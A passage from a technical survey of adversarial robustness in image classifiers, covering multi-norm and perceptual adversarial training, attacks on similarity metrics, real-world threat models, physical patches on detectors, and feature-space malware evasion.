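No classifier can avoid this. The L∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an input labelled +1, and the L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input labelled −1. Both results then have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. They follow exactly the same distribution but have different correct labels, so any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that ignores its input already gets 50% under each.

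Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. A shift can move the strong feature to a position that normally holds a weak one. A classifier that ignores every position the strong feature might reach resists these shifts, but it then depends on the weak features, which the L∞ attacker controls.

They note that real data are more complicated than this problem. On CIFAR-10, the conflict was partial. With budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, a network trained on L∞ changes had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. A network trained on L1 changes had 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and still had 53.4% under L∞ attacks.

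### How thresholds hide gradients on MNIST

On MNIST, the first tests of an L∞-trained network against perturbations in other norms were misleading. The table compares this network with one trained on L2 perturbations. The Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack use only the predicted label, not gradients.

| Attack on MNIST | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| L2 budget of 2, PGD | 78.1% | 74.7% |
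| L2 budget of 2, Boundary Attack | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| L1 budget of 10, gradient attack | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| L1 budget of 10, Pointwise Attack | 15.0% | 89.7% |

Gradient-free attacks show that the L∞-trained network has hardly any robustness to L2 perturbations. It seems more robust to them than the L2-trained network when both are tested only with PGD.

Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the threshold filters in the first layer, which Mądry and colleagues had already noticed. These filters return zero below a brightness of about 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the filter, so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot switch them on or off by changing a black or white pixel. The loss there is flat but smooth, and PGD can search it properly.

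An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels by 0.5 each, which takes all of them past 0.3. But the gradient through a filter that returns zero is also zero, so PGD has no information about which 16 pixels to raise. The loss stays flat until a pixel crosses a threshold, then jumps. An attack that tries changes and checks the predicted label can find these jumps.

The thresholds become a problem only when training covers other norms as well as L∞. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together, and these networks also learned thresholds, which protected them against L∞ changes but masked the gradients used by the L1 and L2 attacks. So even training with a strong multi-step attack can lead to gradient masking.

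The L2-trained network could also have lowered its training loss by learning thresholds. Its training instead led to a solution with a higher training loss that was much more robust to other attacks. This seems to have been luck, since the training wasn't designed to produce it.

### Training on a union of balls

The obvious remedy is to make the perturbation set S a union of several balls, so that the attacker may pick whichever ball does the most damage to each image. The inner maximisation then has to search all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this:

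- **Maximum:** run a separate attack in each ball and train on the change with the highest loss.
- **Average:** run the same attacks and train on all the resulting changes.

Both need one full attack per ball, so three balls roughly triple the attack's computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes a single attack called multi steepest descent. At each iteration, it computes one gradient and uses it to find the steepest L∞, L2 and L1 steps. It projects each result onto the matching ball, runs the network on all three and continues from the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore follow an L∞ step with an L1 step, which separate attacks cannot do. Because every result is projected onto one of the balls, the final perturbation always lies in their union.

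The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack in every ball failed.

| Training set | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 ball | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Union, maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Union, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
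| Union, steepest step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L∞ training, the steepest-step method had 2.7 points lower L∞ accuracy and 2.2 points lower clean accuracy, but triple the accuracy against the union. That is a worthwhile tradeoff when the defender doesn't know which norm an attacker will use.

The loss of accuracy was much larger on MNIST, where the budgets were 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. The steepest-step network kept 58.4% accuracy against the union, compared with 42.1% for the maximum method and 34.9% for the average. But its accuracy under L∞ attacks was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for a network trained on the L∞ ball alone. The steepest-step network had learned fewer threshold filters, which fits the explanation of Tramèr and Boneh.

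The maximum method would solve the problem exactly if each separate attack found the true maximum in its ball, so its poor results must come from weak attacks during training. It was also hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried gave the maximum method more than 40% accuracy against the union, whereas about 40% of the settings gave the steepest-step method more than 50%.

The L1 figures in the table may overstate robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the L1 ball alone resisted gradient attacks reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks reduced its L1 accuracy to 7.9%. The tests were also run before Croce and Hein worked out the exact L1 projection in 2021, so a modern L1 attack might lower the figures.

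### Mixing two kinds of change

In a union of perturbation sets, the attacker can still use only one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the perturbation budget, for example by using 40% of it for L∞ noise and 60% for a rotation.

Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by splitting the perturbation budget between two norms. If the full L∞ budget can lower the margin by 1.0 and the full L1 budget by 0.6, an even split lowers it by at most 0.8, which is less than L∞ alone. But combining noise with rotation can do more than either alone, even against a linear classifier, because rotation moves pixels around instead of adding something to each one.

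Deep networks trained with the maximum method roughly followed this pattern:

| Dataset and changes | One kind per image | Mixture allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations or shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotations or shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

The last row shows a 21-point drop for a network trained on both kinds of change. Adding more kinds of change to the training set therefore doesn't protect against their combinations.

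### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width and height. Because an attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, the researchers could try 775 combinations on every image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

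| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| PGD, L∞ ball | 1.2% | 6.0% | – |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

L∞ training gave almost no protection against adversarial rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the network far more vulnerable to them. Even without an attacker, a single random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9%.

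PGD was a poor attack for rotations and shifts. The loss has gradients with respect to the angle and shifts, so Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 gradient steps on them. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7% of images correctly. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts reduced this to 20.1%, and searching the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. When they plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. PGD tends to stop at the nearest low peak, whereas in an L∞ ball it reaches about the same loss from almost any starting point.

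They therefore replaced PGD in the inner maximisation with random search. For each training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. It beat training on random rotations by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, which again shows the advantage of training on the maximum loss rather than the average. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1%, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it fell by 1.3 points.

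At test time, the network can also classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of an image and return the most common label. Combined with worst-of-ten training over a slightly wider range, this voting raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the grid to 82%. The best ImageNet result with voting was 56%.

### Attacks that nobody trained on

A defender can add rotations to the training set only after thinking of them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to know how a network copes with attacks its designer had not considered. They kept six attacks for testing only:

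- L1 changes
- elastic warping, which stretches parts of the image smoothly
- changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores
- artificial fog
- artificial snow
- Gabor noise, a striped texture

The attacker uses gradients to adjust the fog and snow, and light snow placed this way can do more harm than heavy random snow.

Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues divided a network's average accuracy under an attack by the accuracy that networks trained on that attack can reach, and multiplied by 100. If a network has 40% accuracy under fog and fog-trained networks reach 80%, its fog score is 50. They averaged the scores over several strengths of each attack, including strengths at which people can easily see the change.

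The table shows networks trained on L∞ balls of increasing size, using 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L∞ training therefore helps against other attacks, especially at small budgets, where it helps a lot. Above 8/255, the score on unseen attacks falls while the L∞ score keeps rising for a while. A designer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the 16/255 network, although the 4/255 network is more accurate and resists unseen attacks better.

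Training on an L2 ball worked better, with a best average of 50.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%. It improved the score on every unseen attack except fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Both averages were far below the scores above 80 that came from training directly on an attack.

Some methods that use no attacks in training also helped a little. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0. More data has helped a great deal inside the ball, but it seems to help little against unfamiliar attacks, at least without adversarial training.

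### A distance computed by a neural network

The designer would not need to list kinds of change if one set contained every change that people can't see. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to approximate such a set with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that others had developed to predict how different two images look.

LPIPS compares what happens inside an image network when it processes the two images. At each layer and each position in the image, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to an L2 length of 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is then

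d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. If one image gives (3, 4) and another gives (6, 8), both normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is 0. If the second image gives (4, 3) instead, it normalizes to (0.8, 0.6) and the distance is 0.28. LPIPS thus depends on the channels' relative responses, not their overall strength.

To test how well the distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of images, each for one second, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. With LPIPS computed by AlexNet, the average distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over many images, while an attacker looks for the exceptional image on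 which the distance is wrong.

### The perceptual attack and what training on it achieves

The inner maximisation now searches for the highest loss subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, and both parts of PGD become harder. The steepest step is no longer a simple function of the gradient g. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels, a small change v alters φ by about Jv, and the best step is proportional to

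(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

For an ordinary L2 ball, φ(x) is x, J is the identity matrix, and the formula gives the usual step along g. For LPIPS, J is far too large to invert, so the program approximates the step with the conjugate gradient method. The set is irregular and non-convex, so the projection is approximate too.

A different attack proved stronger. It drops the hard limit and maximises

margin loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε),

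so the attacker pays nothing inside the set and an increasing penalty outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a harmful change within the limit. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version that doesn't search for the best λ and may end slightly outside the set. Perceptual adversarial training with this version takes nearly the same time as ordinary PGD training.

They computed the distance with either a fixed AlexNet or the classifier itself. When they used the classifier, the perturbation set changed whenever the weights did. The table shows CIFAR-10 results. "Warping" moves pixels smoothly, and "recolouring" changes colours consistently across the image. The perceptual attack in the last column has a distance limit of 0.5, measured with AlexNet.

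| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ ball | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four attacks, maximum | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

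Perceptual training matched or beat training on all four attacks, although it used none of them and took a quarter of the time. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, with JPEG changes added as a fifth attack, its accuracy against all five was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that warping, recolouring and L∞ noise that people find equally visible have very different Lp sizes but similar LPIPS distances. A moderate LPIPS limit covers most of these perturbations, but an Lp ball large enough to include them all would also contain drastic changes.

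Perceptual training lowered L∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.0% to about 30%, and the AlexNet version also lost a lot of clean accuracy. More seriously, the perceptual attack (last column) left at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet, so these networks are not robust within the kind of set they were trained on. Perceptual training gives useful partial protection against narrower attacks, but resisting every imperceptible change remains far off.

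### The distance can be attacked too

LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so small changes to an image can make it wrong. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies, and kept the 12,227 sets where everyone asked had picked the same copy as closer to the reference. They then used PGD to alter that copy, changing each pixel by at most about 4 of the 255 brightness steps, until LPIPS ranked it as the farther one.

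| Distance | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| Structural similarity | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS, a later learned distance | 21% | 67% |

These percentages cover only the sets on which the distance originally agreed with people. LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did (92% compared with 80%), but was much easier to fool. Ghildyal and Liu also found that examples made to fool LPIPS could fool every other distance they tested, though usually less often.

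An image that people can't distinguish from the original may therefore lie outside the LPIPS set that the network was adversarially trained on. The experiment increased the LPIPS distance between similar images. It did not test whether a visibly different image can get a small distance, which would put invalid adversarial examples inside the set.

Newer distances have the same weakness. DreamSim, which combines three large vision transformers, agreed with people on 96.2% of image sets in a similar test. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked the reference image, and agreement fell to 46.3% with an L2 budget of 0.5 and to 0.9% with a budget of 2.

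### A distance with a proof

LipSim is a replacement with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues built its network from 1-Lipschitz layers, so a change to the input never produces a larger change in the output, measured in L2 norm. LipSim then scales the output f(x) to length 1 and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. Changing one image by δ can therefore change its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂.

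The guarantee also covers rankings. Suppose a reference image is closer to copy A than to copy B, and the two distances differ by m. No change to the reference with an L2 length below

m / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂

can reverse the ranking. With m = 0.1 and outputs 0.5 apart, the guaranteed radius is 0.2.

The limit on the layers makes the network less expressive. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it to imitate DreamSim, and it agreed with people on 85.6% of the sets, about 11 points less than DreamSim. Under attack it did far better than DreamSim, with 72.2% agreement at an L2 budget of 2. The robustness that can be proven is much weaker. The version tuned most strongly for robustness agreed with people on 82.9% of the sets without an attack, and its rankings were both correct and provably stable for 66.4% of the sets at a radius of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42.

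All of these radii are smaller than the L2 budget of 0.5 usual on CIFAR-10. The certificate for a perceptual distance covers only a small L2 ball, so it does not guarantee that the distance stays reliable under warping or a change of lighting. The experiments covered image comparison and search, but did not use LipSim to limit perturbations in adversarial training of classifiers.

### Sets learned from examples

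The perturbation set can also be learned from examples. In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed training a generator on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two different lights. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set contains every altered version of an image that the generator can produce from codes within a fixed L2 ball.

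Defining the perturbation set as a ball of a generator's codes keeps the inner maximisation simple, because PGD can search that ball as it would search a ball of pixel changes. Methods that certify an L2 ball can also work on the codes. But the guarantee covers only what the generator can produce. If its training data had no hard-edged shadows, the set may not contain any, and nobody can tell this from the certificate. The method also needs suitable image pairs, which are easy to make for artificial blur but much harder to collect for real-world changes.

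### Measuring how far a change points towards another class

In 2025, Muthukumar and colleagues proposed projected displacement, a measure that needs no separate perceptual network. It measures only how far a change moves the image towards another class, whereas a norm counts a change of a given size as equally dangerous in many directions.

They call a direction u unsafe if moving the image far enough along it would change the right label. Let g(u) be the distance to the point where that happens. The threat of a change δ is

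max over unsafe u of max(u · δ, 0) / g(u),

where u has length 1. In a made-up example with two pixels, suppose the only unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the label changes after a distance of 0.8.

| Change δ | L2 length | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.98 | 0 |

The allowed perturbations are those with a threat of at most ε. In the exact version, setting ε below 1 excludes all invalid adversarial examples. If a perturbation δ changes the correct label, then its direction is unsafe and the label changes no later than the end of δ, so the threat is at least 1. An Lp ball offers no such guarantee unless the distance to the nearest image of another class is known.

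The exact version can't be computed, because it would require the right label for every possible image. Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimated the unsafe directions from the training data, using the directions from the image to training images of other classes. Each direction rules out changes beyond a flat boundary, and the remaining set is convex, so an attack can project onto it efficiently. They adapted AutoAttack to this set and used it to test networks from RobustBench. On ImageNet, they found the measure competitive with DreamSim at distinguishing harmless changes, such as noise, blur and compression, from changes that alter the label.

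The estimate loses the guarantee of the exact version. A change at right angles to every direction on the list has a threat of zero, even if it turns the picture into an unfamiliar example of another class. Designers can add information, such as which classes are closely related or which part of the image contains the object, but someone has to supply it.

### What a wider set costs

The options for a wider perturbation set differ in which perturbations they cover, how hard it is to find the worst one, and how hard it is to test the trained network.

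| Perturbation set | What it includes | Finding the worst change | Testing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Lp ball | Small pixel changes of one kind | PGD, with simple projection for L∞ and L2 | AutoAttack, and certificates for some networks |
| Union of balls | Small pixel changes of several kinds, but not mixtures | A combined attack, or one per ball | Strong attacks in each ball, some without gradients |
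| Rotations and shifts | Changes described by three numbers | Random search, since PGD gets stuck | A grid that covers nearly every case |
| LPIPS limit | Most faint changes, with unknown gaps | Approximate steps and projections | Attacks only, and the results depend on the chosen network |
| Learned generator | Changes like those in the example pairs | PGD on the codes | Attacks and certificates, but only for images the generator can make |
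| Projected displacement | Changes that do not point towards known images of other classes | PGD, with projection onto a convex set | An adapted AutoAttack |

Rotations and shifts are the hardest case for PGD, but they are the easiest to test because a computer can try almost every combination. The LPIPS set is the broadest, and its test results are the least certain. If an attack finds no adversarial example, the network may be robust, but the approximate projection may also have left part of the allowed distance unused, or the network's gradients may be masked.

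Defences also become harder to compare. Two research groups that choose the same Lp norm and budget use the same perturbation set. If each classifier computes its own LPIPS distance, the sets differ, and one classifier may have higher robust accuracy only because its set is smaller. Computing the distance with a fixed AlexNet solves this problem for testing, as long as everyone uses the same weights.

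Union training is probably the most practical choice at present for a designer who expects several kinds of small change, since it keeps the exact projections and the established attacks. A small random search over rotations and shifts is also worth adding where objects may appear at an angle. Neither choice gives much reason to expect robustness to kinds of change left out of training. The perceptual methods offer more against such changes, but their robust accuracy is only about 30% against four or five attacks together.

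## Real attackers, physical objects, software and text

Even the wider perturbation sets mostly assume an attacker who receives an image and has to stay close to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers face such a limit. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker gets a random input from the data and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but few discussed a real system that someone might attack in this way.

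### Five kinds of limit

Gilmer and colleagues call any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake an adversarial example, whether or not it resembles another input. They sort attackers by what they can submit:

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
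| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise worn past a camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| No limit | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual Lp rules come closest to the first row of the table. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind cropping or a wide border, though both are large changes in any Lp norm. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

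Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make a change to the input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. A fainter change often helps attackers because people take longer to notice it, but attackers who can't make one can usually use a more visible change instead.

They also examined the examples used in other papers. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, without knowing anything about machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, a disguise that also fools the guard is more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

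The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is much less robust when attackers face looser limits on how they can change the image. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only the background pixels around each digit. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also caused a misclassification after a median of six tries, without access to the weights.

### Attacks that change nothing

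An attacker who can choose among inputs may not need to alter any of them, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes it easier. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needs about 21 tries on average against Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network, but only 8 against their PGD-trained one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases test error should be assumed to make a system less secure.

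Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate passage. An attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models, and a count of errors on ordinary test images does not measure this. He suggested choosing a model by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, the model's overall accuracy is

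(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

Of the same two CIFAR-10 networks, the one with standard training has 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD, while the PGD-trained one has 87.3% and 45.8%. If all errors are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network is the better choice only when q, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above about 16%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

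### Replies to the critique

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answered with a case they consider a perfect fit, ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download the classifier and compute its gradients. The network has to get particular advertisements through and wants readers to notice nothing odd. The researchers made barely visible changes that misled seven visual ad detectors with a 100% success rate. One perturbation worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. In another test, a picture posted by one Facebook user made the blocker hide another user's post.

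Ad blocking is the best realistic case for a small perturbation set, although an advertiser would probably accept a slightly visible change if readers didn't mind it. The blocker also has to work almost instantly, which rules out slow defences.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the Lp ball in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They acknowledge the complaint that the attacker it assumes is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and also too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel. They answer that Lp robustness is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. If a meaningless pattern can change a model's answer, the model is relying on something no person would consider relevant, whether or not anyone exploits it.

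Mangal and colleagues add that methods for Lp balls carry over to other sets. For example, the angle of an image's rotation can be limited to an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball, even though the resulting pixel changes do not form an Lp ball. They also doubt that anyone can define general similarity precisely enough for a proof, since a neural network that judges similarity can itself be fooled.

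These are good reasons to study the Lp ball, but they support it more as a test of model quality than as a security measure. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would also work elsewhere.

### What attackers have been seen to do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

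This sample may leave out the most successful attacks. The detector would confidently classify a page that fooled it completely as harmless, so the page would never reach the experts who review uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

They attribute this to the money and effort an attack takes. An attacker picks the method that works with the least of both, and a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the early ones block attackers who send many queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but this ignores human work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on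 their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue run by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little new evidence.

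### Glasses and stickers

Someone who attacks a camera system usually has to alter an object in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene and can look like anything. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patches from their perceptual set because they can be plainly visible. Patches also lie far outside the usual Lp balls. A 7 by 7 pixel sticker on a 32 by 32 colour image covers 147 values. If each value changes by 0.5, the change has an L2 length of 6.1, about 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and an L∞ size of 0.5, about 16 times the usual budget for that norm.

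Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether Lp training helps against physical attacks. One attack put patterned glasses frames, covering 6.5% of the pixels, on the faces of ten people. The most robust network trained with L∞ PGD, at a budget of 8/255, was less than 70% accurate without an attack and less than 40% accurate under a strong one. Randomised smoothing did worse, at under 20%. Another attack put stickers on stop signs. Most PGD-trained networks did little better than an ordinary one, and the best stayed below 50% accuracy under stronger attacks. Smoothing reached slightly over 60%.

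The same networks were much more robust to the Lp attacks they had trained against, so training had worked, but on the wrong perturbation set. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the ball with a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. The inner maximisation then has two parts:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and keep the position with the highest loss.
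2. Run PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle and leave the rest of the image alone.

A 7 by 7 square fits into a 32 by 32 image in 676 positions, and a full search needs a forward pass for each. A faster version uses the input gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries only those. After training on such squares, the network correctly classified over 90% of attacked stop signs with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. It still recognised every unaltered stop sign and about 95% of all traffic signs. A network trained on rectangles also resisted the glasses much better than the PGD-trained ones did, although glasses are not rectangular.

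The stop-sign test used only 40 images, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The researchers added the glasses and stickers digitally. This probably makes the test harder than a physical one, since a printed pattern has to work despite changes in angle and light.

Letting the attack choose a new pattern for each image seems to matter. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), face-recognition models trained on attacks with one sticker resisted that sticker better, but the success rate of attacks with a different sticker changed by at most 3.06 percentage points.

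### Training object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector has to find every object, draw a box around it and label it. An attacker might wear a patch, or clothes covered in a pattern, to stop a detector from finding people. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on two kinds of change at once. The altered image is

x + M · δ_patch + δ_global,

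where M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Values inside the patch can change by up to the full brightness range, while δ_global covers the whole image and is limited to 4/255. Projection is as simple as before, since each part only needs clipping to its own limit.

The program must place the patch at a random position within the object's box. If the position were always the same, the detector could use the patch to locate the box, much as an FGSM-trained classifier can infer the label from the perturbation. The program then divides the patch into a grid and keeps the half of the squares with the largest gradients. Free training requires only about as much computation as ordinary training.

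Training on small patches alone gave little protection against patterned clothing, which covers much more of a person than a patch does. Doubling the patch size made robustness worse, perhaps because a large patch can hide the object completely. Adding the faint global noise worked better. Li and colleagues measure success by average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing pattern, their detector scored 60.2% and 56.4% at finding people, and one of these scores was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. An L∞ ball is therefore useful as part of a larger set of perturbations, even though no attacker could apply such noise to a real street.

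Most other patch defences try to find the patch and remove it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defences against 94 kinds of patch. None of the defences used adversarial training. Across eleven detectors, average precision for detecting people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best one. These patches targeted only the detectors, and attacks adapted to the defences got past many of them.

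Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera almost directly. Attackers do not always need the weights of the detector they target. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches optimised on two detectors also greatly reduced the performance of others, and printed versions remained effective in real scenes.

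### Programs that must still work

Malware authors have no reason to keep a file similar to an earlier one. Their main constraint is that the program must still work, so they can rewrite or encrypt large parts of the code. Some defence papers assume that an attacker starts from a random sample and changes only a few of the features that a detector measures, which Gilmer and colleagues find implausible.

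A malware detector often turns a file into a list of features, such as which system functions the file uses. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that gradients can guide changes to these features, if someone can build a real file with the changed values. The perturbation set then contains every change that corresponds to a working program with the same harmful effect.

Suppose a malware detector uses four yes/no features, and a malicious file has the values (1, 1, 0, 0). The malware needs both features that are present to work. The gradient of the loss is (−4, −1, 3, 2), and the attacker may change one feature. Removing the first feature would raise the loss the most, by about 4, but it would break the malware. The best valid change is to add the third feature, which raises the loss by about 3.

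If every absent feature can be added freely, projection is still easy: it sets the change to 0 for features already present and clips it to between 0 and 1 for the others. A final rounding step then makes each value 0 or 1. But features often depend on one another. A traffic record with 10 packets and 1,000 bytes has an average of 100 bytes per packet, and raising only the average to 110 describes traffic that cannot exist. PGD that treats each feature separately can easily produce such a record.

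There is no projection formula for unrestricted changes to a program's code. The nearest feature list may not match any working program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. An attack can instead use a list of edits known to preserve behaviour. It applies an edit, measures the new file's features and keeps the edit if the loss has risen. Training on such attacks covers only the edits on the list.

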